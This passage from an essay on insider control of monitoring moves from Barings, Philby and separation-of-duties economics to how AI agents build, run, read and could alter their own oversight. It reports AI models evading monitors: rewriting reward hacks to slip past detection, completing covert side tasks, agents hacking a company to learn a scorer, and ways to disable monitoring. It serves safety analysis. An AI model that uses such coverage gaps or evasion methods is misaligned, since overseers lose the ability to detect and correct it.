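David Wheeler answered with a method he called *diverse double-compiling*, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It checks a suspect compiler with the help of a second compiler from somewhere else:

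1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source. The resulting program won't match the suspect's machine code, because two compilers rarely translate the same source identically. It should behave in the same way, though, because it comes from the same source.
2. Use this new program to translate the suspect's source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

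If the suspect compiler came from its published source, the two files should be identical. Thompson's compromised compiler would fail this test because it contains malicious code that is absent from the source, and an uncompromised second compiler would not add that code.

Diverse double-compiling needs a compiler that gives the same output every time it translates the same source. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack, because a date stamped into the file or an ordinary bug can also cause one. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source to check for malicious code.

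Wheeler's reply requires that the second compiler not contain a trick that affects the suspect compiler's source in the same way. It can have bugs, or even its own secret password for an unrelated program. If each compiler has an independent 1% chance of carrying the trick, the chance that both carry it is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the same person had access to both, that chance could be close to 1%, and the second compiler would add almost no protection.

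The lotteries had independent certifiers but depended on the association, and so partly on Tipton, for the file that those certifiers examined.

### Nick Leeson's two jobs

An insider who runs the monitoring has control over what other people's checks turn up. Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a British merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995. He was also in charge of settlement, the office that confirms trades, pays for them and checks the bank's records against those of the exchange. Settlement staff are supposed to raise the alarm when they find a trade they can't explain, but in Singapore they would have reported it to Leeson.

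The official inquiry by the Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England, published its report in July 1995. It traced the losses to an account numbered 88888, which Leeson had opened in July 1992. Banks commonly keep an account for trades made in error until someone sorts them out, so its existence was unremarkable, but Leeson used it to hide unauthorised trades. Within days of opening it, he had a computer consultant change the software so that reports to London left out the account's trades. He therefore had a hand in building the monitoring as well as running it. He also had false entries made to cover the shortfall.

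According to the inquiry, the hidden losses stood at £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million a year later. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, more than the bank could survive. Barings had regarded Leeson as one of its most profitable traders because London could see the accounts that received the profits but not the one that held the losses.

Barings' own auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and warned that Leeson could override the controls, because he could start a transaction and then have his staff settle and record it as he wished. They recommended taking away some of his settlement duties. They didn't find account 88888, and he was still in charge of both offices when the bank failed.

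Leeson could ignore a gap between the bank's records and the exchange's, but he still had to meet the exchange's demands for cash. Futures traders have to deposit more as their losses grow, so Leeson had to keep asking London for money. In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London tried to reconcile the Singapore accounts and found a gap he couldn't explain. Leeson fled on 23 February, while his colleagues were pressing him about it.

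### Kim Philby and the Soviet section

In 1944, MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, put Kim Philby in charge of its new section for work against the Soviet Union. He had been a Soviet agent for about ten years. In his memoir, *My Silent War* (1968), he describes scheming on Moscow's instructions to get the job ahead of a colleague. Nobody disputes the appointment, but the book is a poor guide to his motives because he published it while living in Moscow.

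Philby's job became useful to Moscow within a year. In the late summer of 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a diplomat in Istanbul, offered to sell the British the names of Soviet agents in London. He said one of them headed a counter-espionage section. The head of MI6 gave the case to Philby, as the obvious person to deal with it. Nickolas Sharp was later in a similar position when his employer put him on the team repairing the damage he had caused.

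Philby warned his Soviet contact and arranged to go to Istanbul himself. By the time he arrived, about three weeks after the offer, the Soviets had taken Volkov back to Moscow. Volkov had asked the British not to discuss him by telegram because he feared Moscow was reading their messages, so a slow response looked like ordinary caution. Philby didn't need to remove any records, since MI6's files could accurately show that Volkov had made an offer, that the responsible officer had gone to meet him and that the meeting had never happened.

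As head of the section, Philby could decide that a lead was weak, that it could wait, or that he should follow it up himself. Someone in his position could also do honest work on cases that posed no threat to him or to Moscow, and the results would give superiors less reason to examine the cases the section had not pursued.

Philby had no such control over other people's sources. American codebreakers working on old Soviet telegrams uncovered his fellow spy Donald Maclean, who fled to Moscow in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, who had been living in Philby's house in Washington. The CIA would no longer work with Philby, and MI6 had him resign, though it had no proof against him. Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary, told Parliament in 1955 that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country.

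As Ben Macintyre recounts in *A Spy Among Friends* (2014), the case revived in 1962 when Flora Solomon, an old friend of Philby's, reported that he had tried to recruit her as an agent before the war. An MI6 colleague confronted him in Beirut in January 1963, and he partly confessed. He escaped to Moscow later that month.

### A hard case: the engineer with a deadline

An honest engineer has until Friday to write the alert rules for a new system, which will also cover her own team. The team's automated account moves thousands of files every night and sets off 300 false alarms. She exempts the account, meaning to write a better rule later, and then moves on to another project.

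She has building access because she can write the rules that apply to her. She has a *conflict of interest*, a position in which someone's own interest could distort their duty to someone else. She hasn't *exploited* it, which would mean using the position to benefit herself at the expense of that duty. Tipton had a conflict of interest from the day he began writing software for games that his friends and relatives could play, and he exploited it when he added the three dates.

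The difference matters for how the company should treat her, but not for what the alarm detects. Anyone who can use the team's account can now copy files without setting it off, and next year that might include a thief who has never met her. When assessing its monitoring, the company should count the exemption as a gap regardless of her character.

Her honesty may even have widened the gap. She knows and trusts her colleagues, so she will tend to treat whatever they usually do as normal. An outsider might have asked why one account needed to reach so many files. The deadline would have pushed her towards the exemption anyway, since it takes a minute to write and a careful rule might take days.

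The rule itself is sometimes evidence of intent. A lottery has no innocent reason to stop using its Geiger counter on three evenings a year, whereas exempting a noisy account has an obvious one. Many cases fall between these two. Leeson's account could have passed for a routine error account by its name alone, so investigators had to look at what he put in it.

An organisation that treats every conflict of interest as a sign of wrongdoing will probably hear about fewer of them. The engineer would mention her exemption if she expected somebody to help her fix it. The formal rule against such roles exists partly so that nobody has to judge whether a particular engineer is honest.

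### Inside or outside the monitoring

| Insider | What he could decide not to see | Time from first known use to exposure | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipton | A draw that ignored the Geiger counter | About 9 years (2005 to 2014) | Iowa's refusal to pay an unnamed winner, a shop's recording, and people who knew his voice |
| Leeson | A gap between the bank's records and the exchange's | About 2½ years (1992 to 1995) | The exchange's demands for cash, and a clerk from London |
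| Philby | A lead that pointed to him | About 6 years to his removal (1945 to 1951), and 17 to his confession | American codebreaking, and an old friend |

In all three cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the monitoring that the insider had built or ran, though sometimes from inside the organisation. The clerk who couldn't reconcile Leeson's accounts worked for Barings but didn't report to Leeson. Iowa's rule on naming winners was a lottery rule, but Tipton had no power to waive it.

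Internal monitoring may succeed more often than the table suggests, because its successes rarely become famous. If a bank's settlement office catches a trader in his first week, the bank dismisses him and nobody holds an inquiry.

The insiders were eventually exposed, but the delay did harm. Rhodes had spent his winnings or shared them with Tipton years before the police came, Volkov was beyond help within weeks, and Barings could no longer be saved. Barings could have acted earlier without finding any of Leeson's false entries. About four months before the collapse, its auditors had reported in writing that he held two jobs that should have been separate.

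## Separation of duties and who checks the checker

Barings' auditors were applying separation of duties when they objected to Leeson's two jobs. This old bookkeeping rule assigns a sensitive act and the check on it to different people. If an independent office settles the trades, a trader who wants to hide a loss from it has to fool the people there or recruit one of them.

### What the rule requires

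The best-known statement of separation of duties in computer security is *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military security concentrated on keeping secrets, but businesses worried more about false records, and Clark and Wilson took their remedy from accounting. A company divides each transaction into parts and gives each part to a different person. When it buys a machine, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, and a third authorises the payment. A payment for a machine that never arrived then has no matching delivery record.

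Clark and Wilson's basic rule for software was that anyone who creates or certifies a program for changing the company's data may not run it on the real data. A dishonest change to the programs then takes at least two people. Tipton wrote the lotteries' software and also serviced the machines that ran it, the kind of combination the rule forbids.

NIST covers separation of duties in control AC-5, which STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* reproduces. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, and set people's access to its systems accordingly. NIST adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. Otherwise one person could give himself access to a file and then tamper with the record of having done so. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says the organisation must also consider all its systems together,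 because a violation can span several of them. For example, a clerk's rights in the purchasing and payment systems might each look harmless, but together let her pay herself.

Duties are separate only if one person's misconduct would show up in somebody else's work. Merely dividing up the work does not achieve this. If one clerk handles suppliers from A to M and another handles N to Z, each still orders, receives and pays for everything from her own suppliers, so neither would notice the other's fraud.

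Requiring two people to approve an act, such as deleting a log, is narrower than full separation of duties because it applies only before the act. Separation of duties can also expose wrongdoing afterwards. For example, a clerk who records deliveries approves nothing, but her records would reveal a false payment. Two-person approval can also leave a serious gap, for instance if the same two people approve every deletion and keep the only record of their approvals.

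### The regress

Suppose Barings had taken settlement away from Leeson and given it to a manager. She would then have decided what the settlement office reported, so she would have been an insider with running access to the monitoring. The bank could have appointed someone to check her work, but that person would have had the same power one level up. The argument runs:

1. An organisation should monitor anyone who could do serious harm unnoticed.
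2. Whoever runs a check could do such harm, by passing what they ought to report.
3. So every check needs a further check on the person who runs it.

No finite staff can satisfy this. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced both sides of this question to antiquity. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

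The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 to end the chain of monitors with an owner. When people work as a team, it is hard to see who is slacking, so the team needs a monitor, who might slack too. Alchian and Demsetz would let the monitor keep whatever money remains after he has paid everyone else. Slacking would then reduce his own income, so no one would need to monitor him.

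Making the checker an owner works fairly well against neglect, but an owner who judges his workers' performance also decides how much he owes them, so he can save money by claiming that they did badly. Ownership also doesn't help when the harm falls on outsiders, or when nobody can own the outcome, as with the FBI's mole hunt.

Hurwicz thought an endless series of guards, each checking the one before, was possible but not inevitable. The usual economic model of a game lets players choose only among legal moves, and his analysis adds illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds if the players do better by staying within the rules. This condition does not require an endless series, and he gave several examples of how a short one might be enough.

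Some checks don't need a guard, such as a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some people have the power to enforce a rule and are honest enough to do it without supervision. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they might be rare. Voters can also act as a check by dismissing a corrupt official. Others may enforce rules out of ambition. Hurwicz described an agency where staff passed a share of their bribes up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

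One way to make sure every guard is watched is to arrange them in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so three guards are enough. But Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that monitors in a circle have indirect control over their own monitors. Guard 1 could threaten guard 3 with a bad report unless guard 3 stops pressing guard 2 to be strict with guard 1. The circle might work among strangers, but three colleagues who depend on each other's reports have an obvious reason to write favorable ones.

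### Ann, Bob and the till

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed paying the monitor in a way that makes him do his job without anyone watching him. An earlier draft, Rahman (2010), begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till each night, so she hires Bob to count it and report any mismatch with the bills. He can invent mismatches if she pays him a bonus for each one, or skip the counting if she pays him the same whatever he reports.

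Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay.

Suppose counting takes effort that Bob values at $5, and Ann takes money on one night in ten. She offers him $50 for finding a mismatch and $5.56 for correctly reporting none. If he never counts and always reports no mismatch, he averages 0.9 × $5.56, or about $5. If he always reports a mismatch, he averages 0.1 × $50, which is also $5. If he counts, he averages $10 in pay, which leaves $5 after subtracting his effort. All three choices are equally good for him, so a few cents more for each correct report will make him count.

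If Ann takes money on only one night in a hundred, the reward for finding it has to rise to $500, but Bob's average pay stays at about $10. So tests can be rare if the rewards are large enough, but Ann can't stop testing altogether, because Bob could then report no mismatch every night and always be right.

Ann doesn't have to watch Bob, because she already knows the right answer. Rahman also proved a more general result about the regress. If no test can distinguish Bob's shortcut from counting, his reports must be just as informative as if he had counted, whatever anyone else does, so the shortcut does no harm. Ann only has to deter shortcuts that a test could reveal.

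Under this deal, if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his pay by telling her the truth. This doesn't happen in Rahman's model, because the owner also pays the workers in a way that keeps them honest, so the only violations are the ones she arranged. In a real restaurant, Ann would have to look into the mismatches she hadn't caused and pay Bob for the genuine ones.

Planted tests are common outside economic theory. According to Rahman, the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and police departments in Oakland and New York have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who handed them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks such as judging image quality, mixes in images whose quality is already known.

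### What a planted test can measure

A few planted violations are enough to expose a reviewer who is merely lazy, if he recognises every violation he reads. Suppose a company plants ten and he skips half the files at random. The chance that he finds all ten is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098,

or about 0.1%. A reviewer who read every file would find them all.

Most reviewers recognise less than that. In the invented chain of detection, reviewers recognised 60% of the misconduct they looked at, so a careful reviewer would find about six of the ten planted violations, and one who skipped half the files would find about three. If the company sets the pass mark at four, the careful reviewer fails about 5% of the time and the one who skips files passes about 35% of the time. With 40 planted violations and a pass mark of 18, these error rates fall to about 2% and 3%. The planted violations also have to look real,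 or the reviewer can learn to spot them and ignore everything else.

A reviewer who shields only one friend can pass every test that plants violations at random, because he reads each file carefully and reports everything except his friend's misconduct. As with the engineer who exempted his own account from the alerts, the planted violations would rarely involve the person being shielded, and a single miss would prove little.

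Planting more violations in each file is of limited help because the company doesn't know who the reviewer's friend is. A careful reviewer who misses any given violation 40% of the time would miss all five planted in one file only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Five misses would therefore be good evidence of shielding if the company knew whose file to test, but if it has to plant five violations in each of 1,000 files, about ten files would look shielded by chance. The friend can also defeat the test by telling the reviewer which violations are really his, so that the reviewer can report the planted ones.

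### Collusion

NIST says the purpose of separating duties is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", as quoted in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*. The rule no longer protects the organisation if the people on both sides cooperate. Rahman acknowledged that his contracts have the same weakness, because the worker who takes part in a test can tell the monitor about it.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal publication 1986) made collusion central to the economics of supervision. Its model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would like to keep from the owner, and can hide this evidence but can't forge it.

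Suppose the supervisor's silence is worth £1,000 to the worker, and the owner pays a £600 reward for evidence. The worker can offer the supervisor £800 to suppress it. The supervisor gains £200 over the reward and the worker saves £200, so both prefer the deal to an honest report. The owner can prevent the deal by raising the reward to £1,000, because no bribe would then benefit both.

Rewarding a supervisor for what he reports makes his income depend on whether there is anything to find. If he dislikes risk, the owner has to pay him more on average to make up for it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes this as the central trade-off in Tirole's model. A bribe is worth less to the supervisor than its face value, because the parties must hide it and can't enforce the bargain in court. If a secret pound is worth only 60p to him, a reward of £600 is enough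 to match a £1,000 bribe.

It is much harder for an employer to outbid a bribe when the insider has more to lose. A spy facing life in prison would pay almost anything for a reviewer's silence, and no employer can promise every reviewer a reward that large.

An employer may be able to disrupt the bargaining more cheaply by varying the supervisor's reward and telling only the supervisor what it is. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £1,000. A high bribe costs the worker more and a low one is likely to fail. His best offer is £500, which the supervisor turns down half the time. A fixed reward of £500, the same on average, would never stop a deal. Varying the reward works only if the supervisor can't prove to the worker how much it is.

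The worker can also pay the supervisor in advance to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor has found. A supervisor who has stopped looking altogether will miss planted tests too, so they are good at catching him, but they are bad at catching one who still looks and keeps quiet about one person.

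An insider can keep a reviewer quiet with threats instead of bribes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a worker who can threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to have reported him. A larger reward for reporting may not persuade a frightened reviewer to speak up. A company can give the reviewer some protection by also opening investigations at random, so that an investigation doesn't show that somebody reported.

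Strulovici studied collusion within the regress, using a chain where each monitor investigates the one before. A monitor's reward for exposing misconduct must be at least as large as the penalty for it, because the culprit would pay up to that amount to keep the monitor quiet. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating, so false accusations must be penalised too. If the reward is £100 and the next monitor would get a false accuser punished 80% of the time, the penalty must be at least £125. The accuser would pay up to £125 to avoid it, so the next monitor's reward must be at least £125, and the penalty for that monitor's own false accusations at least £156. Ten levels after the first, the reward exceeds £900.

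No organisation can keep adding monitors to check its other monitors forever. Strulovici proved that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have any upper limit, nobody in such a chain investigates honestly. The failure spreads backwards from the end of the chain, because a monitor who expects no honest check on his own report has no reason to make it honest.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that every monitor is purely selfish and that any two neighbours can strike a bargain whenever both would gain. Strulovici took it as evidence that institutions need people with ethical motives, like Hurwicz's intervenors. A few such people make a big difference. If four monitors in five would report misconduct whether or not anyone checked them, and their honesty is independent, the chance that three in a row would all hide it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So although an infinite chain of purely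 selfish monitors would be useless, three levels of mostly honest people can protect quite well.

### When two reviewers are worth more than one

A company can also assign two reviewers to the same files. An insider then has to win over both, and a reviewer who wants to protect a friend can't do it alone. Strulovici notes that using several monitors at each level might make collusion harder, though the monitors then have to agree on their findings.

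A second reviewer also catches honest mistakes, but how many depends on whether the two make the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1%. Now suppose that 5% of violations defeat both reviewers because of a shared blind spot, perhaps because the same person trained them or because both are AI monitors from the same family of models. Each still misses 10% overall, so among the other 95% of violations each misses 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, the share that both miss is

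0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3%, more than five times as many as before. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would bring the figure down only to about 5.0%. With fully independent reviewers, a third would have cut it from 1% to 0.1%.

The company can't find the blind spot its reviewers share by comparing their reports, because neither ever reports a case from it. If the company checks what share of one reviewer's findings the other missed, it gets 5.3%. It might then multiply that figure by itself and conclude that the pair miss about 0.3% of violations, when the true figure is about eighteen times higher. Planted violations can reveal the problem, but only if whoever plants them thinks of the kind that both reviewers overlook. It helps to choose reviewers with different training, tools and managers, and to let each finish before seeing the other's conclusions.

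Having a colleague can also make each reviewer less careful. If each misses 35% of violations, together they miss about 12%, even if their misses are independent. A single careful reviewer who misses 10% would do better.

### What separation costs

Every extra approval takes time. If a server failure costs a company £5,000 an hour and the second approver takes two hours to answer the phone, the rule has cost £10,000. Many companies therefore let an administrator act alone in an emergency and have someone else review the work the next day. The review can detect misuse but can't prevent it, and the reviewer needs a record that the administrator can't alter.

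A second administrator may also cost more than she saves. Suppose she costs £50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a £1 million fraud from 3% to 1%. She saves an average of £20,000 a year, which doesn't justify the post, though she would also cover for illness and holidays. If £10 million were at risk, she would save £200,000 a year. NIST also takes the stakes into account. According to STIG Viewer, it recommends AC-5, its separation-of-duties control, for moderate-impact and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones.

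The rule is hardest to follow in a small organisation with one competent administrator. His manager could sign off on his changes, but if she doesn't understand them, her signature adds little protection and may lead others to think somebody has checked them. An organisation with two competent people doesn't need to divide the roles permanently. Each can do both jobs, as long as neither checks his own cases.

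An organisation with only one administrator can pay for a few hours of independent checking a month. It can send copies of its logs to another firm for someone there to read, or at least lodge the log's root hash with an outsider. It can also make the administrator take two weeks' leave while a contractor does his job, which tends to expose any fraud that needs daily attention. Even an owner who knows nothing about servers can read the bank statements and ask the bank to refuse any large payment she hasn't approved herself.

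## What access AI systems have to their own monitoring

AI developers now give their models some of the jobs that Tipton and Leeson held. Models write software, debug the tests that measure them, and read records of other models' work to look for misconduct. A language model by itself only produces text, but it becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. An agent with its own permissions on a company's computers is an insider.

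Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and publishes long reports on the risks they pose. Other developers may give their models just as much access but write less about it. Because Anthropic is reporting on itself, its admissions of flaws in its monitoring deserve more trust than its reassurances, since it has little reason to invent flaws.

### Building

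Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and how the developer tested them. According to the card, staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its abilities are measured.

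Anthropic thought the risk had not been significant because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason seems only partly circular. A model that can interfere with its tests might also interfere with what they reveal about its goals, but Anthropic's evidence also included external testing and research into the model's inner workings, according to a review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

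One of the card's main conclusions also didn't depend much on the test scores. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had planned to rule this out if the model scored below certain thresholds, but the model roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. If Opus 4.6 had tampered with the tests to look less capable, one would expect lower scores.

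*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that the card admits the circularity without resolving it. That objection seems fair. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the forecaster Peter Wildeford was also troubled that Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. Anthropic expected the problem to grow, because teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The honest engineer who exempted her team's account from the alerts was under similar time pressure.

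OpenAI made a similar disclosure that month but presented it as an achievement. When it launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it said its staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's August 2026 risk report describes the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither source shows how much of the monitoring code Claude wrote. If monitoring made up 2% of all merged code, for example, people could have written all of it and Claude would still reach 80% overall by writing about 82% of the rest.

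Who checks the code matters more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model than Opus 4.6. According to the update, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and a Claude model also checks each change for errors, security holes and effects that don't match its stated purpose. Research code goes through this process less consistently. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August report that people no longer do most of the reviews, though Anthropic may not agree. If he is right, models from one family write most of the company's code and also do most of the checking.

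A model can also help build a monitor by generating its training data. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily to generate data, and said in April that it usually filters and reviews monitor training data less strictly than other training data. A misaligned model could therefore try to influence what a later monitor misses without writing any monitoring code. Anthropic thought its existing monitoring would make it hard for a model to write the code for such a dataset undetected.

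### Running

Claude models do most of the work of watching what Claude agents do inside Anthropic. They read the records after the fact, in stages:

1. One monitor reads what an agent writes, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers or acts.
2. Another monitor reads the agent's instructions as well. It covers a sample of the traffic, plus everything the output-only monitor has flagged.
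3. A further stage discards common kinds of false alarm and summarises the most worrying cases.
4. Researchers read around 50 records a week and pass on anything serious.

In April both monitors were copies of Opus 4.6, so an older model was watching a more capable one. By August the monitor that also reads instructions was Opus 4.8, according to Mowshowitz. Coverage in April, for most internal users, was as follows:

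| Internal use of Claude | Monitor that reads output only | Monitor that also reads instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent software | All output that includes a chain of thought | 25% of steps in which the agent acts |
| Other use with signs of tools | 5% of output that includes a chain of thought | 0.2% |
| Extra sample of all use | None | 0.02% |
| Most evaluations | None | None |

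A 25% sample is better than it sounds. If the monitor can see everything the agent has done up to the step it samples, an act in the middle of a long job gets several chances of review. With independent sampling, an act followed by nine more steps has a

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94,

or 94%, chance of appearing in at least one sample.

The monitor that also reads instructions did well in most of Anthropic's tests. It flagged 93% of the 69 cases in which Mythos Preview had completed a secret side task assigned by the researchers. It also flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic, far more than the researchers could read, so the filtering stage discards 95% of the flags. Anthropic tested that stage by planting five records of simulated misconduct in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. With only five trials, the true share of such records that would reach them could be from about 28%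 to over 99%. The same stage held back two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the genuine cases. He thought losing genuine cases was tolerable if the losses were random, but dangerous if they followed a pattern.

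Anthropic considered whether a Claude monitor might deliberately protect another Claude model. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading records themselves, including a substantial minority chosen at random or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. Anthropic also set up artificial situations in which a misaligned monitor might have reason to overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, and saw nothing worrying. These tests are weaker evidence, because Opus 4.6 did most of the grading and Anthropic doubted that the situations were realistic.

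Monitors can also miss the same problems unintentionally. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. People who read random samples can find some of what the models miss, but 50 records a week is a small sample for a company that uses agents all day.

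Claude models also help to judge how independent and how safe they are. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had made the ratings. If those models tend to overrate or underrate Claude's part in the research, the index is wrong by the same amount. Managers may rely on the index when they decide how closely to supervise the work.

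Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", and the August risk report also includes a review by a model. The reviewing model criticised the report and, according to Mowshowitz, shared his concern that training may come to fit the company's safety tests in subtle ways. This is mildly reassuring, though a model could honestly criticise many things and still omit the most important problem.

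### Reading

Agents work with the documents and code of the company that monitors them, so they may come across descriptions of the monitoring. Sometimes the company gives them this material deliberately. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack messages, documents and the codebase for the review of the August report. A model needs such access to review well, but it presumably also learns more about the company's safeguards than an ordinary agent would.

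A model can also learn about its monitoring from its training data, if someone has published a description. Anthropic left the most serious known weaknesses out of the public version of its April report, partly to keep them out of future training data. It conceded that its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and so fails Kerckhoffs's test. A model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict the gaps in coverage.

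When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, none of them named the ones the company had in mind. Anthropic thinks it more likely that the models didn't know of these weaknesses than that they knew and didn't say so, largely because its tests suggest that they are bad at keeping secrets.

The same report describes an experiment on how seeing a monitor's reasoning helps a model evade it. During training, Anthropic monitors for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. The researchers took records of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to detect. With one attempt and no feedback, it lowered the detection rates, but every hack still scored above the level at which Anthropic would call the problem severe.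 When the researchers gave it up to 50 attempts and let it read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level.

The two conditions differ in the number of attempts as well as in the feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback alone helped. Anthropic also regards the second condition as unrealistically harsh, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor and they would not normally get such feedback. Even so, the result suggests that a monitor that catches a model guessing at how to evade it may miss one that can see the monitor's feedback and try again.

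In April, a skilled person could exploit a weakness in the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents much more reliably than a model that had read about it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring, and the best strategy got past it almost every time. When models generated attacks using varying amounts of detail about that strategy, the monitor caught 14 of the 15 groups of attacks.

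In the clearest case of agents seeking this kind of knowledge, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a July 2026 test of their hacking skills. METR's August report found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Hanssen wanted to know whether the FBI suspected him, whereas the agents seem to have been looking for the rule somebody would use to judge their work, much as a student might look for the marking scheme. The comparison is limited because investigators can infer an agent's motives only from what it wrote and did, while Hanssen also explained himself in interviews.

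### Altering

Anthropic's April report says that Mythos Preview does not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who may do what on the company's systems. An agent that could change these settings might give itself access to the logs, much as Schulte restored his own privileges. But the model works on security and on the safeguards for released models, and Anthropic occasionally gives it what the report calls "relatively sensitive internal access". The company did not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the six kinds of serious harm it considered, which range from inserting hidden flaws in code to running an unmonitored copy of the model.

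Permissions have also widened quickly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine. Crashing a service is different from editing its logs, but an agent that can stop a service can probably also stop it from recording logs.

An agent also doesn't necessarily need special permissions to escape the monitoring. In April Anthropic said that its system offered "some simple ways to disable monitoring", and Mowshowitz quotes the same admission from the August report. An agent that could use one of these ways has altering access under the definitions used here, even if it doesn't know that the way exists.

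Anthropic's monitoring has found a model being dishonest about its actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions in a million, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

AI monitoring has a further weakness with no close counterpart among human insiders. Much of it depends on the chain of thought, which the model itself writes, so a model that could control that text could leave things out from the start.

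Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning fully and accurately, but it claims that Mythos Preview can't do long, complicated reasoning without some of it showing in the text. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Its answers didn't get worse, so it was apparently not hiding useful information in the wording. In another, they gave it a secret task alongside its main one. Among runs with long chains of thought, it completed the secret task undetected only about 3.8% of the time, though that was up from roughly zero for earlier models.

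A mistake in training may have made the text less reliable. If a developer rewards a model partly for what its reasoning looks like, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but because of a technical error, the software that assigns rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6, which was also the monitor. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed how the models reason.

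People can also remove the monitoring. The August report describes unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee was running them and the company did not log that use. The agents therefore had no record to alter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

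### Outside checks

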